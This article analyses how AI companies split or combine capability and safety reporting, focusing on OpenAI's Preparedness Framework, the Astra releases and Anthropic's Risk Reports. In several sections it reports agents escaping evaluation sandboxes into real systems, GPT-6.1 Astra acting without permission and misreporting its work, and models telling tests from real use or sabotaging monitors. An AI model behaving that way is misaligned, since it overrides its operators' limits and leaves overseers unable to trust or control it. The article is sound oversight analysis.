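# Separate reporting on safety and capability in AI companies

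## How AI companies report on capability and on safety

When an AI company reports separately on safety and capability, one group measures what a new model can do, and another measures how the model behaves and whether the protections around it hold. The two groups report their results through different managers, in different documents, or both. A line of reporting is the chain of people through which a finding reaches someone who can act on it.

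Separate reporting matters because some risks depend on both capability and safety results. A model that can break into computer networks poses a modest risk if nobody can get it to do so, and an unreliable safety filter does little harm on a model with no dangerous skills. Someone who sees only one kind of result cannot tell whether there is a problem.

Much of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from the companies' own policies on severe risks. Twelve companies had published such a policy by the end of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) presents extracts from all twelve side by side.

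### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with its safeguards removed or reduced. A safety evaluation tests how a model behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance or size of harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users, or disconnecting the machine it runs on from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after taking both capability and safeguards into account.

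In a hypothetical example, a model with its refusals trained away completes 60 of 100 break-in exercises, and the released version has filters that stop 95 of every 100 requests for that kind of help. If the two figures are independent, about 3 requests in 100 end in a working break-in (0.05 × 0.60). If the company then trains a better model that completes 90 exercises and keeps the same filters, the figure rises to 4.5 in 100, a 50% increase, while the safety team's result stays the same. Real figures are unlikely to be fully independent, since an attacker who gets past a filter once will use the same trick again.

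Under OpenAI's policy, evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Otherwise, a model that can hack might score badly on a hacking test because it declines to answer, and someone might later find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are relevant to both capability and safety reporting. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, a model must break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The company can treat a high score as a capability milestone, but the same score gives the people responsible for safety a reason to strengthen the safeguards. The exercise is also hazardous because the model runs with protections off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that testing in this way is safe only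 if the test environment is properly contained. The capability team therefore needs a working safeguard before it can take its measurement.

The two lines also work at different times. Bengio and colleagues report that company policies commonly require a capability evaluation before the company adds safeguards, and afterwards either an analysis of residual risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These policies therefore bring the two lines together at the end, but whether this happens in practice depends on who answers to whom and who reads which reports.

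### Three meanings of "reporting"

"Reporting" can also mean who manages whom. A safety team may answer to the executive who runs model development or to someone outside that chain. The published policies contain little about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found no policy that described a central function for coordinating all the company's work on AI risk. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. A company may well employ a risk officer its policy doesn't mention, so the scores are better evidence of what companies have promised than of how they are run.

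It can also mean which internal documents reach the people who decide. Here the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* differ a good deal:

- At Microsoft, the executives who approve a release receive assessments of the model from before and after mitigation, along with a recommendation.
- At Amazon, the team that tests for dangerous capabilities reports any result above the company's threshold to the head of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership reviews the safeguards evaluation as part of the decision to launch.
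- At Naver, a South Korean internet company, a working group determines which of the risks under discussion to raise with the board.

Microsoft's executives receive safety and capability findings in one document. At Amazon, capability alerts go to their own list of recipients, and the capability and safety findings are combined later. Naver's board sees what the working group passes on, so its view of both depends heavily on that group's judgement.

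Finally, companies report to the public, often in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. Companies can still filter what reaches the public. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

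A company can combine capability and safety reporting in one respect and separate them in another. For example, two teams under different vice-presidents might send a single memo to a single committee, after which the marketing department announces the test scores in a launch post and the safety results come out three weeks later in a system card. A reader of the public record would wrongly conclude that the company had kept the two apart when making its decision. The opposite case is more worrying. A company might publish one document that covers everything, but which staff assembled after the launch decision from files that no single decision-maker had read together.

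### Independence, silos and the reasons for separation

People who defend separate reporting usually want independence, meaning that safety staff can disagree without penalty, while critics are usually thinking of an information silo, a team or document whose findings do not reach others who need them. A company can have independence without a silo, and vice versa.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes a safety culture as one in which staff can more legitimately communicate risks, question prevailing assumptions and refuse to go ahead when they judge a failure foreseeable. The paper also warns that such a culture is not a component that a company can install. Law can provide part of the protection staff need. Senate Bill 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who disclose a catastrophic danger to the authorities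 or to certain colleagues, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. None of this ensures that ordinary test results pass from one team to another. A safety team may be free to object and still write frank reports that nobody in the launch meeting reads. Another company may share every result with all its staff but tie the safety lead's bonus to the launch date, which leaves the safety lead without independence.

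So merging the teams is a doubtful cure for a silo, and there are decent reasons to keep them apart.

One difference is the expertise required. Judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists, while testing a filter for weak spots takes people who are good at tricking software.

Conflict of interest is the more familiar reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given how that has gone in other industries. A model's developers want it to score high on a coding benchmark and low on a test of cyberattack skills, although the two draw on much the same ability. A team with no stake in the launch has less reason to try harder for a high score on the first test than on the second.

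A full write-up of a biological test, or of a jailbreak that still works, is dangerous to circulate. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential. They suggest showing some material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. A company can restrict access internally in the same way, because the decision-maker needs the conclusion and its limits but can usually do without the dangerous details.

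All three are much stronger reasons for measuring safety and capability separately than for drawing separate conclusions about them. Brundage and colleagues warn of what they call abstraction errors, in which someone evaluates one component in isolation and treats the result as a verdict on the whole system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI reflects a similar view. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that the measures are adequate. Although this separates the responsibilities considerably, the assurance must still go to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body.

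### How a risk falls between the lines

When safety and capability are reported separately, each side may rely on a check that the other never made. In a clear recent example, Anthropic's instructions for a set of cyber tests told its models that they had no internet access, but the test environments, supplied by an outside firm called Irregular, did have access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew of the open connection until a review in July 2026. By September, Anthropic had found four incidents in which a model got into real systems, all of them in evaluations that Irregular had built, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Two teams within one company can make the same mistake if the capability team assumes that security staff have sealed the network and the security staff assume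 that the evaluators have checked it.

Some activities fall outside the scope of both the capability team and the safety team. Suppose the capability team's job ends when it files its scores, and the safety review begins when a product group asks to launch. During the six weeks in between, the company's engineers use the model to write software, and nobody has assessed that use. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if it never goes into an outward-facing product. California's legislators seem to have had the same concern, because Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

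Several findings can each stay below the alarm level of the team that reports them. Suppose the capability team raises an alarm when a model completes half of its break-in exercises, and this model completes 45%. The safeguards team objects if more than 5% of attacks get through the filters, and 4% do. The monitoring team allows itself a day to review suspicious accounts and currently takes twenty hours. All three teams report "within limits", and the company releases a fairly skilled model with a fairly weak filter and slow detection. The company could catch this by setting a limit on total risk, if someone calculated the total. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, so most appear to lack a clear limit to compare that total with.

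The model may change between the two assessments. For example, evaluators might measure its capabilities in March, a product team might give it a web browser in April, and the safety team might test the filters in May with questions written before the browser was added. Each report would be accurate when signed. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Similarly, OpenAI's policy applies again when a significant change, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, means that an existing report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Someone still has to notice the change and decide whether it is significant, which is hard when a model changes through a series of small updates, none of them significant alone.

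A risk can also lose its owner when a company moves it from one policy to another. Suppose a company removes AI-written propaganda from its policy on catastrophic risks and leaves it to the team that writes the rules for users. The old team stops testing for it, and the new team forbids it but has no test for it and no staff to build one. Nobody is then responsible for the risk, even though both documents mention it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally defined risk ownership poorly. In their view, only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners, and seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. The usual remedy elsewhere is a risk register, a maintained list that names an owner for each risk.

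### Questions to put to each case

It is easy to look back at a failure, find two teams that wrote two reports, and blame the gap between them. Nearly every large organisation has two teams that write two reports. Four questions help to separate the cases in which the gap did the damage from those in which it was merely there:

- What did each line know?
- Who received both sets of findings?
- What did they decide?
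- What else could explain the outcome?

The first question has to be answered from what people knew at the time, not from what the investigation later found. If neither reporting line had the finding, the tests were at fault, and better communication would not have helped. This could happen with AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that a dangerous capability may therefore go undetected before release.

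The second question, whether anyone received both reports, does the most to narrow down the explanation. If one executive read both and launched anyway, there was no silo at that level, and the explanation is more likely to be commercial pressure, bad judgement or a reasonable bet that went wrong. If no one received both, separate reporting becomes a serious possible cause. The third question is still needed, because the missing information didn't mislead a decision-maker who would have gone ahead regardless. The fourth keeps other possible causes under consideration, including technical error.

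The second question is the hardest to answer from outside an AI company. Distribution lists and minutes are internal, and Bengio and colleagues note that even policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks. A system card may show that a company had both its capability and safety results by the day of publication, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone had read them together on the day of the decision.

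## OpenAI: separate reports on capabilities and safeguards

OpenAI writes one report on what a new model can do and another on the protections around it. A single committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), reads both. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this procedure. The company published the first version in December 2023 and replaced it with this second version on 15 April 2025.

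OpenAI's written procedures specify who receives both sets of findings. It is less clear how much the committee's assessment influences the company's decisions, and some risks may never reach the committee.

### What OpenAI tracks

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that might cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself.

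To be included on the list, a capability must offer a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be something nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021.

Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attacks small, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

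### The Capabilities Report

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist build a weapon, so OpenAI's staff use proxies, such as questions about troubleshooting the laboratory work involved. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to interpret them, and submit it to the SAG.

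The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or conclude that it has not and recommend no further action. If the SAG is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to get dangerous help out of the model, outside evaluators, or a laboratory study.

The scores inform this decision but don't settle it, because OpenAI wants the SAG to consider all the available evidence, including how good the tests were. That is reasonable because the proxies are crude, and it lets the group act on a worrying model that happened to score low. It also lets the group find reasons to dismiss an inconvenient high score.

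### The Safeguards Report

If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report, which should contain:

- the ways in which this particular release could lead to severe harm, each matched to safeguards and security controls
- how well those safeguards work
- the residual risk
- any notable limits of the information.

OpenAI considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which might cause harm without being asked. To address the risk from malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under pressure, that monitors would catch an attacker in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address the risk of misalignment, it might argue that the model reliably follows instructions, that overseers would catch the model if it didn't, or that the model lacks the access needed to do harm.

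OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, since it can reuse those it has already built and tested. This saves a lot of work, but some safeguards become less effective as models become more capable. An identity check works equally well for any model, but a monitor that caught a weaker model misbehaving may not catch a more capable one.

The second version of the framework also changed how OpenAI tests safeguards. Previously, evaluators could rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on and see how far the scores fell. OpenAI calls this approach "flawed" in its change log without explaining why, but its list of possible replacements suggests the reasoning. A capability test has a fixed set of questions. A model trained to refuse will score close to zero on them, which shows only that it refuses those questions when someone asks them plainly. A determined attacker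 will rephrase them, split the task into innocent-looking pieces, or spend a week looking for a jailbreak. The score also doesn't measure safeguards outside the model, such as account bans and human investigators.

OpenAI now chooses a separate measure for each safeguard. For refusals, it might measure how much effort expert attackers need for each successful attack. For monitoring, it might measure the share of harmful requests that the monitors detect, and for jailbreaks, how long the company takes to fix a new one.

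This is surely a better way to find out whether a safeguard works. But the old scores, though crude, put capability and safeguards on a single scale. The SAG must now weigh a model's success rate at writing attack software against, say, the average time to fix a jailbreak, and the framework contains no formula for this. Its standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the group must use its own judgement to combine the two reports.

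### Who decides

The SAG consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The framework assigns final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee. Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the last word within the group.

After reading both reports, the SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It also considers whether other companies' models already pose the same danger. Leadership then makes the decision, including whether to accept the residual risk.

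Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI says the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule sensibly prevents the committee from vetoing a launch by never finishing its review, but the wording is broader than that purpose requires. It would allow a chief executive to approve a release before the SAG, the only body that must read both reports, had read either of them.

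The main check on OpenAI's leadership is the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. The committee doesn't have to approve each release, so this check depends on the directors knowing when to request a report or review a decision.

Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material, and report suspected breaches of the policy. The design is therefore fairly good at avoiding a silo but weaker on independence, because the people who want to launch choose the people who advise on whether to launch.

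### Where the two reports meet

The Safeguards Report also uses capability results directly. For example, one way to argue that a misaligned model is safe is to show, with a capability test, that it cannot complete long tasks by itself.

OpenAI requires a safeguards report on misalignment for any model that can carry out a long series of actions without human direction and has reached High or Critical in a tracked category. The argument for those safeguards must hold even if tests show that the model can deceive its overseers or sabotage the safeguards. OpenAI also noted in April 2025 that a model with both this kind of autonomy and strong hacking skills might get past the isolation and monitoring it relies on to control every other risk. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's own agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

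These provisions address the sort of risk that separate reports might miss. Their weakness is that they depend on measuring autonomy and sabotage, which OpenAI classes as "Research Categories". OpenAI puts a capability in that group if it can't yet measure it rigorously, or if the capability's main danger is that it undermines protections against other risks. A safeguards report on misalignment might therefore depend on some of OpenAI's least mature tests.

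### Where risks can escape both reports

The framework applies mainly to deployments, meaning new or updated models that OpenAI puts into use. Internal use counts if the system is a substantial advance in what AI agents can do. The framework covers a model during training and testing only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, at the stage when evaluators are still gathering material for a Capabilities Report. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

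The framework can also leave a gap below the High threshold. Once the SAG recommends no further action on a model, nobody has to write a Safeguards Report. OpenAI still does ordinary safety work on the model, but the framework doesn't require anyone to consider that work alongside the capability results. Some kind of cut-off is hard to avoid for a company that releases models often, and a full review of every minor update would soon become a formality. But the cut-off means that a mistake in the Capabilities Report can prevent the Safeguards Report from being written.

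OpenAI removed persuasion from the second version of the framework because it judged that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company now handles this risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It says it still studies how persuasive its models are. But persuasion no longer has a threshold, so a very persuasive model would not trigger either report.

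### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought persuasion back as a risk category in May 2026, under the name "harmful manipulation". The framework explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It sets a much lower bar for serious harm than the older policy, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It also sorts models into three tiers of risk for hacking, for weapons, and for loss of human control.

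OpenAI has no such tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence operations, where much of the harm depends on who is running the campaign. But this approach leaves OpenAI without a settled way to judge how much capability its safeguards against manipulation have to contain.

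The new document adds less about roles than its title suggests. OpenAI's main operating company is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees these risks for EU purposes. The SAG, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer are among those who may propose changes to the document. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, and it does not name an owner for each risk.

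OpenAI must also write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. A later reviewer can then check whether those conditions have arisen without reconstructing the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG) reasoning.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by December 2026. It was still using the Critical rating in November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

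OpenAI's practice had since changed. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. At each stage, staff evaluate both the model and its safeguards. This would close much of the gap before deployment. The SAG's role is less clear, since OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The 2025 framework gives the SAG a firmer role, though the difference may not mean much because it rests on one verb in a blog post, which is not a policy.

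### Astra and the Critical threshold

After a few days of internal tests in early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was developing. It announced this the next day, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond High in cybersecurity.

Before it was certain, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

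That summer, OpenAI also paused certain training for two weeks, but it attributes that pause to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra was not involved. It kept a larger training run on hold until 28 August while it raised the requirements for the training environment.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The evaluators worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it then broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control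 of a well-protected operating system. The evaluation followed the framework's sequence of automated tests and then a deep dive.

The same document covers the safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the models' own refusals, not blocks by outside filters. OpenAI also planted decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

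OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release if it initially restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model on 3 September, 27 days after it first announced that Critical capability was possible.

This is fairly good evidence that the procedure works and connects the two lines of reporting. The company limited development in response to a capability finding before it was sure the finding was correct, and the public could read the capability results and the main safeguard results in one place before launch.

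It is hard to conclude much more than that, because OpenAI had suffered an embarrassing security failure weeks earlier and would probably have tightened its controls anyway. OpenAI also never mentions the SAG in its three posts on Astra from 7 August to 1 September, so outsiders cannot tell what the group recommended or whether leadership followed its advice.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. Under the 2025 framework, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It later paused some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. If those controls count as the missing standard, OpenAI complied, but it was then writing the standard while developing the model that had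 to meet it.

The safeguard evidence was also less settled than the launch documents suggest. OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date and much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Different tests can reasonably give different results, but a committee that had seen only OpenAI's would have had a more favourable view of Astra's safety.

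### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

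The model had become better at completing complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a job is finished. But it sometimes continued without asking permission, and it used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it work through obstacles.

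A capability report alone might have recorded this persistence as progress. Under the 2025 framework, the problem belongs in the Safeguards Report, because one way to argue that a model is sufficiently safeguarded against misalignment is to show that it consistently follows instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra did so less reliably than OpenAI wanted, so the company held back a more capable model.

This case arguably reflects better on OpenAI than the first, in which the company found a dangerous capability in Astra, added protections and launched the model within a month. A safety finding stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra only days before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been welcome.

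However, commercial and safety interests may have favored the same decision. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny that week, having just paused training and other work on its most capable models because an agent had got around its network restrictions. That agent ran on a different model, according to Mint. The public explanation, which came mostly from Jain's comments to *The Wall Street Journal*, shows that the safety findings reached someone with the power to stop the release, but not whether they did so through the SAG.

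### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Someone has to write the reports that the SAG reads. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed severe risks and developed ways to contain them. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* gives a full account of that report. OpenAI reportedly broke up the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing groups, with different people responsible for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology.

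An OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Engadget apologized for its original story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). Engadget understands that the only change was Dylan Scandinaro's departure as head of preparedness. He had joined from Anthropic in February and stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

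The two accounts are more alike than the headlines suggest. Both describe senior specialists leading separate subjects, but they differ on whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI's statement names nobody below Jain who leads preparedness as a whole, and Jain is also responsible for the rest of safety. The *Frontier Governance Framework* had listed a head of preparedness only three months before.

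A central team has clear advantages. Its members can apply the same standard to biology as to hacking, and they are well placed to notice a danger that spans two subjects, such as a model that can both break into computers and work for days unsupervised. The board or a regulator can also hold one person to account. TNW makes a similar argument, that under the old structure a named team was responsible for deciding whether a model had reached a critical threshold.

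Critics of the change tend to underrate the case for placing assessors beside engineers. Warnings can be filed with a central team and forgotten, as TNW also acknowledges. Assessors who work with a model's developers hear about a new tool or a strange test result early, while there is still time to change the design. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the reorganisation in these terms, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". However, assessors may find it harder to deliver bad news to developers they work beside, especially if they share a manager.

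Under both arrangements, the SAG is still responsible for reading the two reports together. The reorganisation also did not stop OpenAI from recognising Astra's capabilities. If the *Financial Times*'s dates are right, OpenAI announced its first concerns about a week after breaking up the team. This is mild evidence against the worst fears about the change, but the tests and thresholds predated it, and a procedure can run for some time on an earlier team's work.

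Whom Jain answers to matters more for independence. TNW reports that OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation in July and that Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, left at the same time. Several outlets report Heidecke's departure, but only TNW reports the move. Brockman's remark is consistent with the move but does not confirm it. If TNW is right, Jain may report to an executive whose main job is to build better models, in which case the two reporting lines would meet well before they reached the SAG.

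## Anthropic: from two reports to one

Until February 2026, Anthropic wrote separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards, much as OpenAI does. It then replaced them with the Risk Report, a single document that covers several models and estimates how much risk remains from each threat. Anthropic's experience is therefore a fair test of whether joint reporting reveals risks that separate reporting does not.

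Both arrangements come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that dates from September 2023. The last version to require two reports was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025.

### The two reports under version 2.2

Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed in full. A model qualified if its test results showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power behind a model with improvements in training methods. A model also qualified after six months of fine-tuning and other refinements. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could order a full assessment in other cases.

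The full assessment had four parts:

- Staff mapped the most likely and most damaging ways in which the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and argued that they had left out nothing important.
- They ran tests to show that the model lacked the necessary skills.
- They tried to draw out its best performance, using a version without safety training and the kinds of tools a realistic attacker would have.
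- They forecast, informally, how much the results might improve before the next full assessment.

Anthropic then compiled a Capability Report, in which it had to argue that the model was far enough below certain thresholds. The lower of the two weapons thresholds, for example, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training who wanted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't make the argument for a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This is a good rule when tests are unreliable, because doubt leads to more protection.

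A model that crossed the lower weapons threshold needed protections called ASL-3, which had a deployment standard and a security standard. Anthropic had to write a Safeguards Report for each. For the deployment standard, the company had to show that the model could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The evidence included attacks by its own testers and proof that the company could find and fix jailbreaks quickly. For the security standard, it had to show that most thieves, including criminal hackers and corporate spies, could not steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Meanwhile, staff assessed the model's capabilities again to check that it didn't need stronger protections.

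Both reports went to the chief executive and the RSO, who decided whether the arguments were good enough and whether to release the model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

On paper, the same two people read both reports, so information about capabilities and safeguards came together at the top. The weakness was that neither report had to estimate the remaining risk. The Safeguards Report assessed whether protections met a fixed standard. A model just past the lower weapons threshold and another just short of the higher one would both need ASL-3 protections, although the second could give much more help to an attacker who got past the filters. Anthropic's testers might well have noticed the difference, but nobody had to express it as a level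 of risk.

Cybersecurity had no threshold, so a model's hacking ability alone, however great, would not have required a Safeguards Report. Anthropic did promise to consult experts, test its models and record important results alongside the Capability Report.

### An early combined argument

Version 2.2 already required one combined argument at its lower threshold for AI research. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The explanation had to cover the model's capabilities, the evidence on its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring.

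Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, shows why safety and capability belong in the same report. It argues that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that the alignment tests found none, and that the model could not have undermined those tests. The last claim relies partly on the model's limited reliability at complex tasks, so if a more capable successor got the same alignment results, Anthropic might have less reason to believe them.

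Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like, so it wrote the combined argument anyway, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. It had already tried the format in a pilot report on the sabotage risk from its summer 2025 models (Anthropic, 2025).

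### The Risk Report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, extended the combined argument to every threat in the policy. The main ones are:

- help for people with basic training who want to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help for better-equipped groups that want to make new and more destructive ones
- sabotage by misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets
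- automation of research fast enough to threaten international security.

For each threat, the Risk Report must present the evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and state the risk that remains. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, covers the capabilities, safeguards and overall risk for each threat together.

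Anthropic must also review its previous report and disclose any notable case where its safeguards differed from what that report described. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to reapprove the ASL-3 safeguards every year but had no equivalent public check on earlier claims.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's subject experts draft the report, and separate internal reviewers look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually also asks outside experts for comments. The chief executive and the RSO then approve the report and promptly share it with the board and the trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. This is a little weaker than the old rule, which required Anthropic to tell the board and the trust about a decision before acting on it. But version 3.0 is stricter when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose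 similar risks, because the board and the trust must then approve the report themselves.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still requires comprehensive internal feedback but no longer promises "separate" reviewers, though Anthropic may still use them. In its change log, Anthropic describes an April revision to the use of internal feedback as mostly a clarification, and the new text makes explicit that feedback can improve the report itself. Even so, separate reviewers were one of the few protections against drafters checking their own reasoning.

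Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all of the company's released models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Between reports, if Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model. If the model is for internal use only, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

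The 30-day rule makes internal use harder to overlook, but the 30 days begin only when the company makes its determination, and staff may have been using the model for some time by then. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate analysis of Claude Mythos Preview dated 7 April, is an example of a report published between regular reports.

### Biological weapons in the August 2026 report

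Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent reading of the document. Its section on biological weapons most clearly shows the benefit of a joint analysis, and also how much such an analysis can miss.

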